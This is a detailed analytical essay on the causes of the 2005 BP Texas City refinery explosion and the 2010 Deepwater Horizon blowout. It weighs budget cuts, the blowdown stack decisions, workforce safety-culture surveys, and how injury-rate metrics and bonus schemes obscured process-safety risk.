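Eleven days before the date on the retrospective analysis, the vice president for refining told refinery leaders that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The message, as the Baker Panel quotes it, asked Texas City not to compromise safety or environmental performance. The manager of the West Plant, the part of the refinery containing the unit that later exploded, repeated this caution to supervisors and told them to make several cuts, including a halt to new training courses.

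### From the 2003 audit to the 2005 plan

In a 2003 review of maintenance and reliability, the West Plant scored below the acceptable minimum on 22 of 24 elements. Its representatives complained that cost-cutting had interfered with their work and that the cuts usually fell on reliability improvements.

That August, managers presented a repair programme costing $150 million over five years, again mainly for infrastructure. One slide listed culture and money as the reasons the refinery was in an "intolerable risk situation". But the same month, the refinery began a project to find more than $30 million in capital cuts and $140 million in extra annual operating profit. BP's refining executives had requested the project because they thought the refinery earned too little for the capital it used. The refinery produced 10 per cent of BP's global refining profit but took 18 per cent of the capital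 needed for environmental and safety compliance.

In September 2003 auditors found the refinery's infrastructure and assets in poor condition. They also described a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent the money they had instead of seeking enough to address known risks. Safety actions passed their deadlines and nobody intervened. The site's leader was disappointed because many of the findings had come up before. In its formal response on the state of the equipment, BP pointed to measures in the 2005 budget, more than a year away.

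In March 2004 a pipe carrying material out of a furnace ruptured in another West Plant unit, causing a fire that did $30 million in damage. In 2003 an inspector had recommended examining the furnace's outlet piping, but nobody did. Workers then found thin pipe when a maintenance shutdown was nearly over, and the unit started up without a repair. BP's investigators, who included the refinery's maintenance manager, described "intimidation to meet schedule and budget". They wrote that the refinery had created an environment in which people justified putting off repairs, and they thought its incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes.

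In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that the site had lost $136 million to process safety incidents so far that year. That was over 90 per cent of the total for all BP's refineries. A few expensive events can dominate one year's figure, and the March fire alone accounted for more than a fifth of the $136 million. The site's 45 per cent share of losses over five years is better evidence of a lasting problem, though Texas City was also BP's largest refinery.

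Three people died at the refinery in 2004. A contractor fell inside a tower in May, and hot water and steam fatally burned two workers in September. In November managers showed supervisors photographs of the 23 workers who had died there since 1974, along with a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work".

In late 2004 BP's refining leadership asked for another 25 per cent cut, which the Baker Panel describes as a challenge to reduce capital spending across the five US refineries in 2005. Texas City had just made more than $1 billion in profit, more than any other BP refinery. Its initial budget papers applied the cut to health and safety spending and to the capital needed to keep the plant running safely. The refinery's leader argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. In February 2005, with a new workforce survey also linking budget cuts to unsafe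 equipment, managers asked visiting executives to restore another $41 million in the 2006 budget.

The 2005 budget cut is better evidence of BP's priorities than of the explosion's cause. The tower overflowed less than three months into the budget year, and the gauge, the alarms and the blowdown drum had already been defective or unsuitable for a long time.

On 20 February 2005 the refinery's health and safety manager wrote in an email, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening." The site's 2005 safety plan, dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

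This forecast was less remarkable than it looks. According to the CSB, federal records show at least ten incidents at the site in the previous 20 years, with ten deaths. If fatal accidents happened at random at a rate of one every two years, the chance of at least one would be:

**over 12 months: 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39 per cent; over 18 months: 1 − e^(−0.75) ≈ 53 per cent**

After three deaths in 2004, anyone who knew the site's history could reasonably have expected another death. The plan shows that managers knew people were likely to die under their supervision, but it does not predict an explosion that would kill 15. The email is closer to such a prediction, though it does not specify a unit or a cause.

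### Tracing one decision: the blowdown stack

The blowdown drum is a better test of whether cost-cutting contributed to the accident than general budget figures, which cannot link a particular saving to a particular failure. The released liquid came out of the drum's stack, and several proposals would have replaced such stacks with flares.

| Date | Proposal or opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
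| 1991–1992 | Amoco's planners propose eliminating stacks that vent to the air | Amoco sets aside no separate money because it does not expect regulators to require the change |
| 1992–1994 | OSHA cites a similar system elsewhere in the refinery and suggests a flare | Amoco contests the citation; OSHA withdraws it in a settlement and does not return to check |
| 1993 | A project would rebuild the sewers and replace all the stacks with flares | Amoco decides not to fund the $400 million cost |
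| 1997 | Amoco replaces the drum and stack that later overflowed | It installs similar equipment, although its own standard required a flare or closed system after a major modification |
| Early 2002 | Engineers designing a flare line for a new unit ask whether it should also serve the older one | BP keeps to the original project and uses a smaller pipe |
| 2002–2003 | A BP environmental project considers turning the drum into part of a flare system | The team chooses another option, which BP later cancels |

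In early 2002, the refinery chose a smaller pipe, which saved $150,000. With future regulation uncertain and money tight, the refinery's operations manager wrote in an email that the site should "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". Connecting the older unit would have cost more than $150,000, however, because it would also have needed a drum large enough to catch escaping liquid.

In the later project, budget cuts affected the choice of equipment. Engineers could not convert the drum without an up-to-date study of the relief valves that discharged into it. Amoco should have completed that study by 1993, but in September 2002 the project team discovered that it did not exist. Budget cuts had delayed it until at least the end of 2004, so the team dropped the flare option. It chose a system that would have diverted some waste streams but left the relief valves connected to the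 drum.

The project's estimated cost then rose from $6 million to $89 million. In April 2003 managers narrowed the project to meeting a legal limit on benzene waste and cancelled the new system for this unit. The earlier decision to drop the flare did matter to the accident, but this cancellation probably didn't, because the valves would still have emptied into the same drum.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a flare system would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity, but the effect would have depended on the system's design. At Milford Haven in 1994, liquid from an overfilled tower reached a flare system, and a pipe leading from the flare drum broke. At BP's Whiting refinery in December 2005, another overfilled tower filled a flare drum and sent liquid into the fuel system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. At the time of the Texas City explosion, industry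 guidance on sizing these drums did not cover releases from overfilled towers. A connection built in 2002 and designed only for vapour might have made the disaster less severe without preventing it.

The stack therefore stayed partly because of cost, but also because regulation was weak and the industry standard was incomplete. The decision about the flare line was made at the refinery, so it is evidence of the financial pressure managers felt there, but it does not show that anyone in London knew about the stack.

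### Why the CSB and the Baker Panel differed on cost

The CSB concluded that cost-cutting had impaired process safety, while the Baker Panel could not determine whether BP had ever "intentionally withheld resources" to save money. Their findings differ partly because only the CSB was charged with finding the causes of the explosion.

The Panel also had weaker evidence about budgets. It did not see the refineries' specific budget requests and allocations, so it could not check whether executives had turned down requests that affected process safety. BP sorted capital requests into those needed to comply with the law and stay open, those needed to sustain the plant, and those for commercial opportunities, but it had no separate category for safety. Historical budget papers were missing, and most of the plant managers from 2000 to 2004 were no longer in those jobs.

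BP staff told the Panel that the first two kinds of request usually received full funding. The vice president for refining could not recall BP ever failing to pay to address a known safety problem. But the vice president and other managers also accepted that BP had invested too little in some of its refineries. The Panel could not tell whether plant managers had failed to see the need for more money, or had asked for less because they thought their superiors wanted that or would reward it. If managers trimmed their own requests, a refinery could be underfunded even if headquarters approved them all.

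Browne gave a similar explanation at staff meetings in October 2006, saying that BP had learned to "make do" when refining was short of money and had gradually become blind to some of the risks. The Panel generally agreed, pointing out that a cut to inspection or maintenance may do no visible harm for years. BP had also received little bad news soon after cutting refinery jobs, and it apparently concluded that it still had the expertise it needed. Executives could therefore have made the refinery more dangerous without meaning to.

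Much of the remaining gap depends on what "intentionally" means. It could mean cutting spending while knowing that safety would suffer, or merely choosing to save money on something that affected safety. The email about the flare line fits the second meaning quite well but is much weaker evidence for the first, because the manager may have seen the proposal as an optional environmental measure.

A strategy that Texas City's managers presented to the head of refining and marketing in July 2004 comes closer to a deliberate trade-off. To save capital, they proposed relying where possible on people and procedures instead of new hardware. They acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error" and proposed more training and better compliance systems to compensate. They named risks to compliance and operating costs but did not mention explosions. Even so, they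 knew they were replacing equipment with human attention to save money, at a site with a record of overdue repairs.

The Panel accepted much of what the CSB said about the effects of the cuts. It reported the same declines in spending and thought BP had not acted urgently enough to make up for them after 2002. But it saw nothing to suggest that anyone had acted in bad faith. The CSB's conclusion did not depend on bad faith. The documents support that conclusion well, but they do not establish that senior executives expected the cuts to kill people.

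### BP's spending after 2002

Some of the spending record favours BP. Budgets for the US refineries rose every year from 2002 to 2006, and Texas City increased its total maintenance spending by 33 per cent in 2003–2004. Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries' costs and performance, found that the site spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity. Managers used this comparison to justify a new goal in 2004 of cutting maintenance spending by 25 per cent. They could reasonably have believed that the refinery was wasting money.

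The CSB replied that unplanned shutdowns and mechanical failures accounted for a significant part of the 33 per cent increase in maintenance spending. The superintendent responsible for the unit that later exploded had reported budget overruns caused by "numerous equipment failures". Repairing equipment after it fails adds to maintenance spending but is not evidence of work to prevent further failures.

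A 33 per cent rise also does not reverse a 41 per cent fall. If maintenance spending fell from 100 in 1992 to 59 in 1999, a 33 per cent increase would bring it to about 78. This is a rough guide, because spending had already risen somewhat by 2002.

The comparison with other refineries is also ambiguous. Ricketts (1994), in *Survey Points to Practices That Reduce Refinery Maintenance Spending*, drew on a decade of Solomon's own surveys and attributed the wide range of maintenance costs to differences in maintenance practices and reliability work. The Baker Panel likewise noted that the industry's reliability leaders often did not spend the most. High spending at Texas City could therefore reflect inefficiency, neglect or both.

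Solomon's figures for 2004 also ranked the refinery 79th of 82 nationally for mechanical availability, roughly the share of time that equipment is not out of service for maintenance. Texas City was spending more on maintenance than its peers, yet its equipment worked less of the time. This was a good reason to change how the refinery did maintenance, but it didn't justify cutting the spending by a quarter before the equipment had improved.

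### Hindsight and the missing comparison

The CSB published more than 20 key documents with its final report, a tiny fraction of those it had reviewed. Its investigators chose them knowing which unit had exploded and which instruments had failed. Any large, old refinery probably has alarming audits in its files, along with complaints about budgets and managers who fear an accident. How much such warnings reveal depends on a ratio:

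**strength of the warnings as evidence = chance of finding them at a site heading for a major accident ÷ chance of finding them at a site that is not**

An investigation of one disaster provides little evidence about how often similar warnings appear in the internal documents of refineries that don't explode. If most refineries have such documents, the warnings could not have told BP much about which site would explode.

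Several details support this objection. In early 2004, BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 audits from across the company and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of the business units. The Baker Panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five US refineries. After the explosion, BP counted 17 blowdown systems handling flammable material at those refineries. Most of the sites with these weaknesses did not have a comparable disaster.

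The warnings at Texas City were also mostly about equipment that was not involved in the explosion. The $235 million recommended in 2002 was mainly for infrastructure, so spending all of it might have left the tower and blowdown drum that failed untouched. In 2003 BP listed the refinery's top 80 major accident risks, and none involved the unit that exploded or any blowdown drum.

One refinery leader refused to make the full 25 per cent cut in 1999. The CSB did not name the refinery or follow its later safety record, so readers of its report cannot use the refinery as the missing comparison or tell whether refusing the cut made it safer.

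Hindsight affected which documents the investigators chose but not what was written in them, which partly answers the objection. More than two years before the explosion, BP's analysts linked the refinery's condition to lower maintenance spending. The refinery's 45 per cent share of process safety losses and its position near the bottom of Solomon's rankings also distinguished it from other sites before the accident. These measures could not predict when or in which unit an accident would happen, but they gave BP grounds for treating Texas City as worse than an ordinary old refinery.

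BP could also have fixed the way it handled repairs without knowing which unit would explode. After the furnace fire in March 2004, its own investigators reported that the refinery had found a defect during a turnaround and started up without repairing it because of the schedule and the budget. A year later, supervisors made the same choice about the tower's level gauge.

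## Surveys and interviews of the workforce

Most of the budgets, audits and emails in BP's files came from managers. Operators, mechanics and drillers left fewer records of what they thought, but consultants questioned large numbers of them in three studies. The Telos Group reported on the Texas City refinery two months before the explosion, and Lloyd's Register visited the Deepwater Horizon about five weeks before the blowout. The Baker Panel surveyed BP's five US refineries in May 2006, when respondents already knew about the Texas City explosion.

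### The Telos study at Texas City

Two workers died of burns at the Texas City refinery in September 2004. Late that year, Don Parus, who ran the site, commissioned the Telos Group, a consulting firm that specialised in safety culture, to find the "brutal facts" about the refinery's management, culture and behaviour. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. The interviewees included 69 supervisors and some of the refinery's leaders, so the interviews recorded the views of management as well as those of hourly workers.

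The consultants reported that production pressure put managers in positions "where it appears as though they must compromise safety". They named production pressure, time pressure and understaffing as the major causes of accidents at the site. Workers ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest, according to *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* (2005), an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN.

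Telos also described an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Its consultants had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people "closest to the valve". Senior staff from contracting firms shared the concern and pointed out hazards that they said other plants in the area did not have. Their comments are especially useful because most of BP's own staff had fewer chances to compare the refinery with its neighbours.

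Many employees said they had felt blamed when they got hurt, or that investigators were too quick to settle on operator error. "After an incident, we add more detail to the procedure and fire the victim," one wrote. These answers may partly reflect a recent policy. In June 2004 the site's leader had told senior executives about plans to speed up the use of punishment and create a "culture of discipline". The policy was supposed to spare genuine mistakes, but the site's 2005 safety plan still listed people "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk.

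The consultants had also never seen so many changes of leadership and organisation in so short a time. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, or Baker Panel, later counted eight plant managers at Texas City in six years, an average of nine months each. It attributed the turnover mainly to BP's difficulty deciding how to run the refinery alongside its nearby chemical plants.

Workers thought these managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents. Telos suggested that this was because injuries and budgets counted for or against a manager immediately, whereas the consequences of saving money on equipment might come after the manager had left. If skipping a repair creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident each year, a manager who leaves after nine months gets the credit for the saving and has only about an 8 per cent chance of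 being in charge when the accident happens. This explanation doesn't require managers to be careless or to misunderstand the danger.

The CSB's account of the study gives few numbers beyond the sample size, so readers can't tell whether the "many" employees who felt blamed were a fifth of the sample or most of it.

The refinery's leaders accepted the findings. On 17 March 2005, six days before the tower overflowed, Parus summarised them in a message to supervisors and wrote that the site's safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

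### The Baker Panel's survey of five refineries

The Baker Panel ran a much larger survey over two weeks in May 2006. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72 per cent) took part. The response rate ranged from 65 per cent at Whiting to 76 per cent at Texas City. Participation was voluntary and anonymous, and the Panel promised not to publish results for any group of fewer than 15 people.

The questionnaire had 65 statements about reporting, management's commitment to process safety, supervision, procedures and equipment, workers' authority, and training. Respondents could agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree, or give no opinion. Some statements described good practice and others bad practice, so agreeing with every statement would not have produced a uniformly favourable result.

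The Panel wrote its own questionnaire because it could not find a suitable one about process safety. No workers at BP or any other company had answered the same questions before, so the Panel could compare only refineries and jobs within BP, at a single point in time.

The Panel acknowledged that a company might be pleased with 60 per cent positive answers in an ordinary staff survey, but it wanted a stricter standard when the subject was catastrophic accidents. It generally considered more than 80 per cent positive and less than 20 per cent negative a good sign. In its view, negative answers near or above 20 per cent deserved more of management's attention, and those above 25 per cent deserved particular attention.

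These cut-offs were a judgement, and the Panel said there was no definitive guidance on where to set them. But strict cut-offs make practical sense because sometimes only one person on a shift notices a fault. If one operator in five would not report it, a fifth of those warnings never reach a supervisor, however satisfied the other four operators are.

One statement read, "I believe a culture exists at this refinery that encourages raising process safety concerns." The table gives the percentage in each group who disagreed or tended to disagree.

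| Group | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 8 | 1 | 23 | 30 | 9 |
| Maintenance technicians | 15 | 2 | 23 | 38* | 9 |
| Full-time health, safety, security and environment staff | 3 | 4 | 29 | 16* | 13 |
| Engineers | 5 | 4 | 17 | 15 | 8 |
| Operations managers | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Contractors | 8 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

*Fewer than 25 people answered.

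At Texas City and Toledo, operators were three to four times as likely as operations managers to give a negative answer. A manager at either refinery who asked only fellow managers would have got a falsely reassuring picture. Cherry Point had no such gap. The most negative group at Texas City was the health and safety staff, whose job was to hear about such concerns. Toledo's 38 per cent is striking but represents at most nine people.

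Contractors at Texas City were less negative than BP's operators, although everyone killed there in 2005 was a contractor. The Panel thought contractors generally felt encouraged to speak up. Contractors may also have been reluctant to criticise a client, even anonymously. According to ISHN, BP's own auditors had reported a "deep-seated lack of respect for contractors" at the refinery in 2005.

Workers responded more positively overall to a statement about whether supervisors encouraged people to "identify and report unsafe conditions". Many apparently trusted their own supervisor more than they trusted the refinery. The Panel's interviews also suggested that workers' willingness to report depended partly on their supervisor.

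The Panel's staff interviewed about 360 hourly workers and contractors and about 350 managers, supervisors and professionals at the refineries. At Texas City and Toledo, and to a lesser extent at Whiting, a significant number of hourly workers said that incidents and near misses sometimes went unreported. Some feared consequences such as being seen as troublemakers or being given less attractive work, and others thought the refinery would do nothing. Several Texas City managers acknowledged that workers had stopped raising concerns because they believed nothing they said mattered.

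Staff chose which hourly BP employees to interview from lists that BP and the union had drawn up together, except at Cherry Point, which had no union and where BP drew up the list alone. Cherry Point also made the best impression in interviews. BP's choice of names is unlikely to explain this, because the survey was open to the whole workforce and only 1 per cent of Cherry Point's operators gave a negative answer about raising concerns.

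### Lloyd's Register on the Transocean rigs

Transocean commissioned Lloyd's Register, a British company that inspects and certifies ships, to review its North American safety culture after what the reviewers called a series of serious accidents and near misses. The review ran from 9 to 26 March 2010. It covered the Deepwater Horizon, the Development Driller II, the Marianas, the Discoverer Clear Leader and Transocean's Houston headquarters, according to the trade publication Energy Voice, which drew on *New York Times* reporting.

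The National Commission's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) gives the total sample as "hundreds" of employees. According to the law firm Parker Waichman, which also cites the newspaper, two reviewers were on the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March and spoke to at least 40 Transocean workers in interviews and focus groups. Transocean had 79 employees on the rig on the day of the explosion.

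The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) states that 43.6 per cent of participants across all the sites said they worked in fear of reprisal if an incident or near miss occurred, and that nearly 40 per cent thought investigations served to assign blame.

Published accounts differ on how common fear of reprisal was among the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The National Commission wrote that 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But Chernoff (2010), reporting for CNN, quoted the survey as finding that only 46.3 per cent felt they could report a risky situation they had caused "without any fear of reprisal". Energy Voice put fear of reprisal on the rig at about 54 per cent, the remainder after subtracting 46.3 from 100. The Commission therefore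 probably reversed the result and understated the fear, although the 54 per cent may include people who were unsure.

Other answers were much more favourable. More than 97 per cent of workers felt encouraged to suggest safety improvements, according to a passage quoted in *Fear Kills*, an article by the consulting firm Ebling Group. Almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the remedy was within the rig's immediate control. The reviewers called the Deepwater Horizon "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management.

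These results are compatible, because suggesting an improvement is much less risky than admitting to having dropped a tool from a height. The reviewers noted that workers were particularly afraid to report dropped objects, and thought this fear came more from decisions made in Houston than from leaders on the rig. They also found that many workers entered false data into the company's system for tracking safety observations, which distorted Transocean's view of the rig. If so, the company's pressure for good safety records was making the records less accurate.

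Some Deepwater Horizon workers said the rig's equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance. In an extract published by the Society of Environmental Journalists, one complained that the rig had never been in dry dock in nine years. Transocean commissioned a separate 112-page equipment assessment from ModuSpec, a Lloyd's Register company. ModuSpec's inspectors listed at least 26 components and systems in "bad" or "poor" condition, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010). Parts of the blowout preventer had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years. Energy Voice counted at least 36 items in poor repair, but the two reports may have been counting different things.

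British inspectors had independently noticed the same fear of blame. In 2009 they visited four Transocean rigs in the North Sea and praised the training and the way the company shared information about incidents. But they warned that a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance" could compromise safety, according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. The problem probably extended beyond one crew and beyond the Gulf of Mexico.

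### How much the answers can establish

The surveys revealed dangers that injury rates did not. A U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigator said in *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues* that managers at Texas City thought they had "turned the corner" when personal safety figures improved, while the culture survey pointed to serious, persistent problems. The workers' fear had some basis. They described poor equipment and too few resources for inspection, and after the explosion the CSB found broken alarms and unfinished repairs in the unit.

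Opinions are weak evidence of a cause. A survey can show that most employees believe understaffing causes accidents, but testing that belief requires comparing accidents with staffing levels. Some respondents may never have seen what they were asked about. The Baker Panel made this point about its own survey and said it did not treat the answers as facts. It also warned that management and labour could use safety as a bargaining chip in disputes over other things.

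Workers can also only report what they know about. Lloyd's Register reviewers wrote that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know" and probably overestimated their grasp of the hazards. For example, nobody on the Deepwater Horizon is known to have realised that the blowout preventer's emergency controls were miswired, so even a crew with no fear of reprisal could not have reported it.

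A good survey result does not guarantee safe equipment. Only 9 per cent of Whiting's operators gave a negative answer about raising concerns, yet workers there had logged abnormal pressures behind the rupture disks for two years and nobody had corrected them. The Panel found that serious departures from safe practice were tolerated at all five refineries, including Cherry Point.

The date of a survey can also affect its answers. By May 2006 the Texas City workforce had lived through the explosion, several investigations and the start of BP's reforms. Before answering, people could watch a video about the survey featuring the head of the CSB, the president of the main refinery union and James Baker. The disaster may have made some workers more critical, while BP's new attention to process safety may have made others more hopeful. The disaster can't fully explain the negative answers, because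 Toledo had not had the explosion and its operators were more negative than Texas City's.

The Telos and Lloyd's Register studies avoid this problem because workers responded before the accidents, but the studies lack a good comparison with safer workplaces. Fear of reprisal was apparently more common on the Deepwater Horizon than across Transocean's other surveyed sites, but it was also common at those sites, and they had no blowouts.

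Nine months after the Texas City explosion, the United Steelworkers union sent a 64-item questionnaire to its local branches at 71 refineries. Of the 51 sites that replied, 90 per cent reported at least one of the conditions that had led to the accident, according to EHS Today's *Union Survey Finds BP Texas City Problems Pervasive Across U.S. Refineries* (2007). That suggests the hazards were widespread, but a site had to report only one of several conditions to be counted, and the answers came from union branches rather than individual workers. The survey therefore offers a partial comparison for refineries, but not the benchmark the Baker Panel lacked.

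Managers received the Telos findings in time to act and agreed with them, but the March start-up went ahead with instruments they knew to be faulty. This may be partly because the findings covered the whole site, which gave managers reason to distrust every start-up but did not identify which one to stop. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Macondo report noted that Norway's offshore safety regulator had found in many investigations that companies received clear and repeated signs of failing barriers but did not recognise them as alarming or handled them badly. A survey can add to those signs, but managers still have to repair the instruments or delay the start-up.

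### Does "culture" explain anything?

Some official reports are open to the criticism that "poor safety culture" merely renames the failures it is meant to explain, because their evidence for the poor culture is those same failures. In its summary, the U.S. Coast Guard listed badly maintained electrical equipment, bypassed gas alarms and inadequate training as signs that Transocean had failed to instil a culture of safety, and then said this failure had contributed to the disaster. The National Commission wrote that BP's safety culture "failed on the night of April 20" and cited what people did that night as evidence.

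Definitions of safety culture can make the problem worse. The Commission quotes one from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that includes "patterns of behavior." Under that definition, routinely bypassing alarms is part of a bad culture, so a bad culture can't also explain it.

Surveys are useful because they measure beliefs separately from the condition of the plant. They also reveal differences between refineries that company-wide policies can't easily explain. BP owned both Cherry Point and Toledo, but 1 per cent of operators at Cherry Point gave a negative answer about raising concerns, compared with 30 per cent at Toledo. Local history and trust evidently mattered. The Panel thought the good cultures at Cherry Point and Carson largely dated from before BP acquired ARCO, the oil company that had owned both refineries.

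To explain an accident, an investigator also has to show that a belief changed what someone did. This link is weak for the Macondo blowout. The Coast Guard noted that no crew member had stopped work for safety or reported unsafe conditions to a government agency, and thought fear of reprisal made such reports unlikely. But the crew members who misread the pressure test may simply have believed the well was sealed. People at the CSB disagreed about whether fear of retaliation was a cause at all, and staff wanted to withdraw recommendations on worker participation, according to ISHN's *Deepwater Horizon*, a commentary that argued for keeping them.

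The evidence that fear or a sense of futility discouraged reporting is somewhat stronger at Texas City, where both workers and managers said it had. Even there, some problems went unreported for simpler reasons, such as computer reports to managers that nobody had switched on.

The point about seat belts is that managers who move on quickly will attend to costs and injuries that show up during their tenure and neglect equipment that may fail after they leave. This point holds up best against the sceptic's objection because it does not depend on the word "culture". A company could check it by comparing overdue maintenance under plant managers who stayed for nine months with that under managers who stayed for five years.

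## Injury rates and process safety indicators: the statistical evidence

Before the explosion, the recordable injury rate at Texas City was a third of the industry average, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB). In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that the rate was the "best ever". The furnace fire and a contractor's fatal fall had happened earlier that year.

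The refinery also kept figures on process safety, and these were getting worse. Losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52 per cent. The refinery's target was to close 90 per cent of its process safety actions, the repairs and other changes that resulted from audits, hazard studies and investigations. Staff closed 95 per cent in 2002 but only 79 per cent in 2004. At the end of 2004, they had closed 33 per cent of the actions that came from incident investigations.

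Chance does not plausibly explain the rise in leaks from 399 to 607 a year. If leaks happen independently and at a steady rate, two yearly counts will typically differ by about the square root of their sum, which is about 32 here, but these differed by 208. More thorough reporting might account for some of the rise, and a simple count gives a dripping flange the same weight as a ruptured pipe. The 2002 study counted just over 80 releases in two years, presumably because its definition excluded many leaks that the later figures included.

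BP's reporting policy required refineries to report deaths, injuries, illnesses and spills to head office, but it did not require any explicit process safety indicators, and it treated oil spills as an environmental measure. At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators tracked process safety data on overdue actions, equipment inspections and relief valve tests. By 2004 none of these data affected the plant's performance contract or anyone's bonus, whereas the injury rate affected both.

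The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, or Baker Panel, found that BP had primarily used injury rates to measure process safety at its US refineries, and added that BP "was not alone in this practice". Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB during its investigation, also feared that the mistake was widespread, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007). The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2014), an industry body, warned plant workers in a safety bulletin that injury statistics are "not good measures of process safety performance".

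### A site with 18 injuries a year

Suppose people work 3.6 million hours a year at a site, equivalent to about 1,800 full-time jobs, and suffer 18 recordable injuries:

**18 × 200,000 ÷ 3,600,000 = 1.0**

If an explosion then killed 15 people, their deaths would raise the rate by only 0.83, to 1.83. That is still well below the average of 3.42 that *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) found at 1,086 US facilities storing hazardous chemicals.

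The injured survivors would raise the injury rate much more than the deaths. If all 180 people injured at Texas City had been recordable cases at this imaginary site, they would have added another 10 to the rate. A disaster can therefore raise the injury rate sharply, but only after it has happened.

The rate is also a poor guide to small changes in everyday safety, because the yearly numbers are low enough for luck to matter. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, calculated how wide a range of underlying rates is compatible with a given record. For k injuries, their 95 per cent range is very close to:

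**(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k + 0.96)) ÷ (hours worked ÷ 200,000)**

For 18 injuries in 3.6 million hours, this gives a range of 0.63 to 1.58. If the site had 12 injuries the following year, its rate would fall by a third, to 0.67. Chance alone could easily produce a fall of that size, though managers would probably be pleased with it. The same researchers calculated that measuring a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way takes about 308 million hours of work, which would take the imaginary site 85 years.

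A site where safety never changed would still improve on the previous year's figure in nearly half of all years. A company that ties pay to that result would then be rewarding people for chance variation.

### What BP and Transocean rewarded

Texas City's bonus scheme gave 50 per cent of its weight to "cost leadership" and 10 per cent to safety, according to the CSB. In 2003 and 2004, the scheme's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. The performance contracts of managers and business units also gave the most weight to finance and cost reduction, and usually gave less than 20 per cent to health, safety and environmental measures combined. These measures covered deaths, injuries, days off work and vehicle accidents.

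The CSB's 10 per cent weighting for safety is lower than the 30 per cent that the Baker Panel gave as typical of the refineries' bonus schemes. Both figures may be right, because the CSB was describing Texas City before the explosion, while the Panel, working in 2006, was describing the refineries in general. If the scheme was worth as much before the explosion as the Panel later reported, the CSB's weightings would have made safety worth 0.6 per cent of base pay to an hourly worker and 4 per cent to a plant manager. Cost would have been worth 3 per cent to the worker and 20 per cent to the manager.

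Despite the three deaths in 2004, BP's refining executives raised the site's bonus scores. The refinery's leader thanked supervisors for safety efforts that had helped to "improve all of our payouts".

Until 2003, the bonus formula also included the closure of process safety actions. The refinery's process safety manager said that closure rates had fallen since BP removed that measure. The removal is a plausible cause, and the timing fits, but budgets were also tight in that period and breakdowns were taking up maintenance money, so two yearly figures are not enough to isolate the effect of the bonus.

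Much of the refinery's safety effort went into watching people work. In 2001 its managers blamed unsafe acts for 90 per cent of injuries, and in 2004 an expanded observation programme produced 48,000 reports. Observers could correct someone working without a harness, but they did not usually examine equipment or management systems. Nobody watching the crew on the morning of 23 March 2005 could have seen that the tower's level gauge was wrong.

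A good injury record could hide a growing process risk. Training, supervision and protective equipment lowered the injury rate, and managers received credit when it fell. Leaks and overdue repairs seldom hurt anyone, so they could accumulate without raising the rate. Managers, including BP executives who had considered intervening at Texas City, then took the improving rate as a reason not to look further.

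The same measures dominated on the Deepwater Horizon. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators* (2012), a presentation of preliminary findings, reports that when the well blew out, BP and Transocean managers were on board partly to celebrate seven years without a lost-time incident (an injury that keeps someone off work). At Texas City, contractors had just returned to their trailers from a lunch in honour of their injury record when the explosion occurred, according to the Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012).

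The document meant to reconcile BP's and Transocean's safety rules for the Deepwater Horizon covered six personal safety issues, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection, but did not mention loss of control of the well. Transocean's assessment of major hazards on the rig produced 27 recommendations, 23 of them about warning signs, protective equipment, storage lockers and waste containers.

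Transocean based its safety bonuses on two measures, the recordable injury rate and a "total potential severity rate" that it designed itself. After 11 people died in the 2010 blowout, the company scored itself zero on the first measure but so high on the second that top executives still received safety bonuses. The second measure's name suggests that it was meant to capture how bad incidents could have been, which makes a high score that year especially hard to defend.

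### Awards and inspections

The Minerals Management Service, the offshore regulator, relied on similar figures. The CSB found that the agency chose candidates for its safety awards mainly on personal safety. It gave BP nine awards between 1989 and 2009 and Transocean six between 1999 and 2008, and BP was a finalist for another at the time of the blowout. The drilling contractors' trade association also ran a scheme that recognised rigs with no lost-time or recordable injuries.

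Onshore, OSHA concentrated its planned inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. By the time of the Texas City explosion in 2005, it had known about the weakness of this approach for 15 years. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. In its report to the President the next year, OSHA acknowledged that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than manufacturing as a whole by the usual measures, and promised to include the risk of catastrophe when setting priorities.

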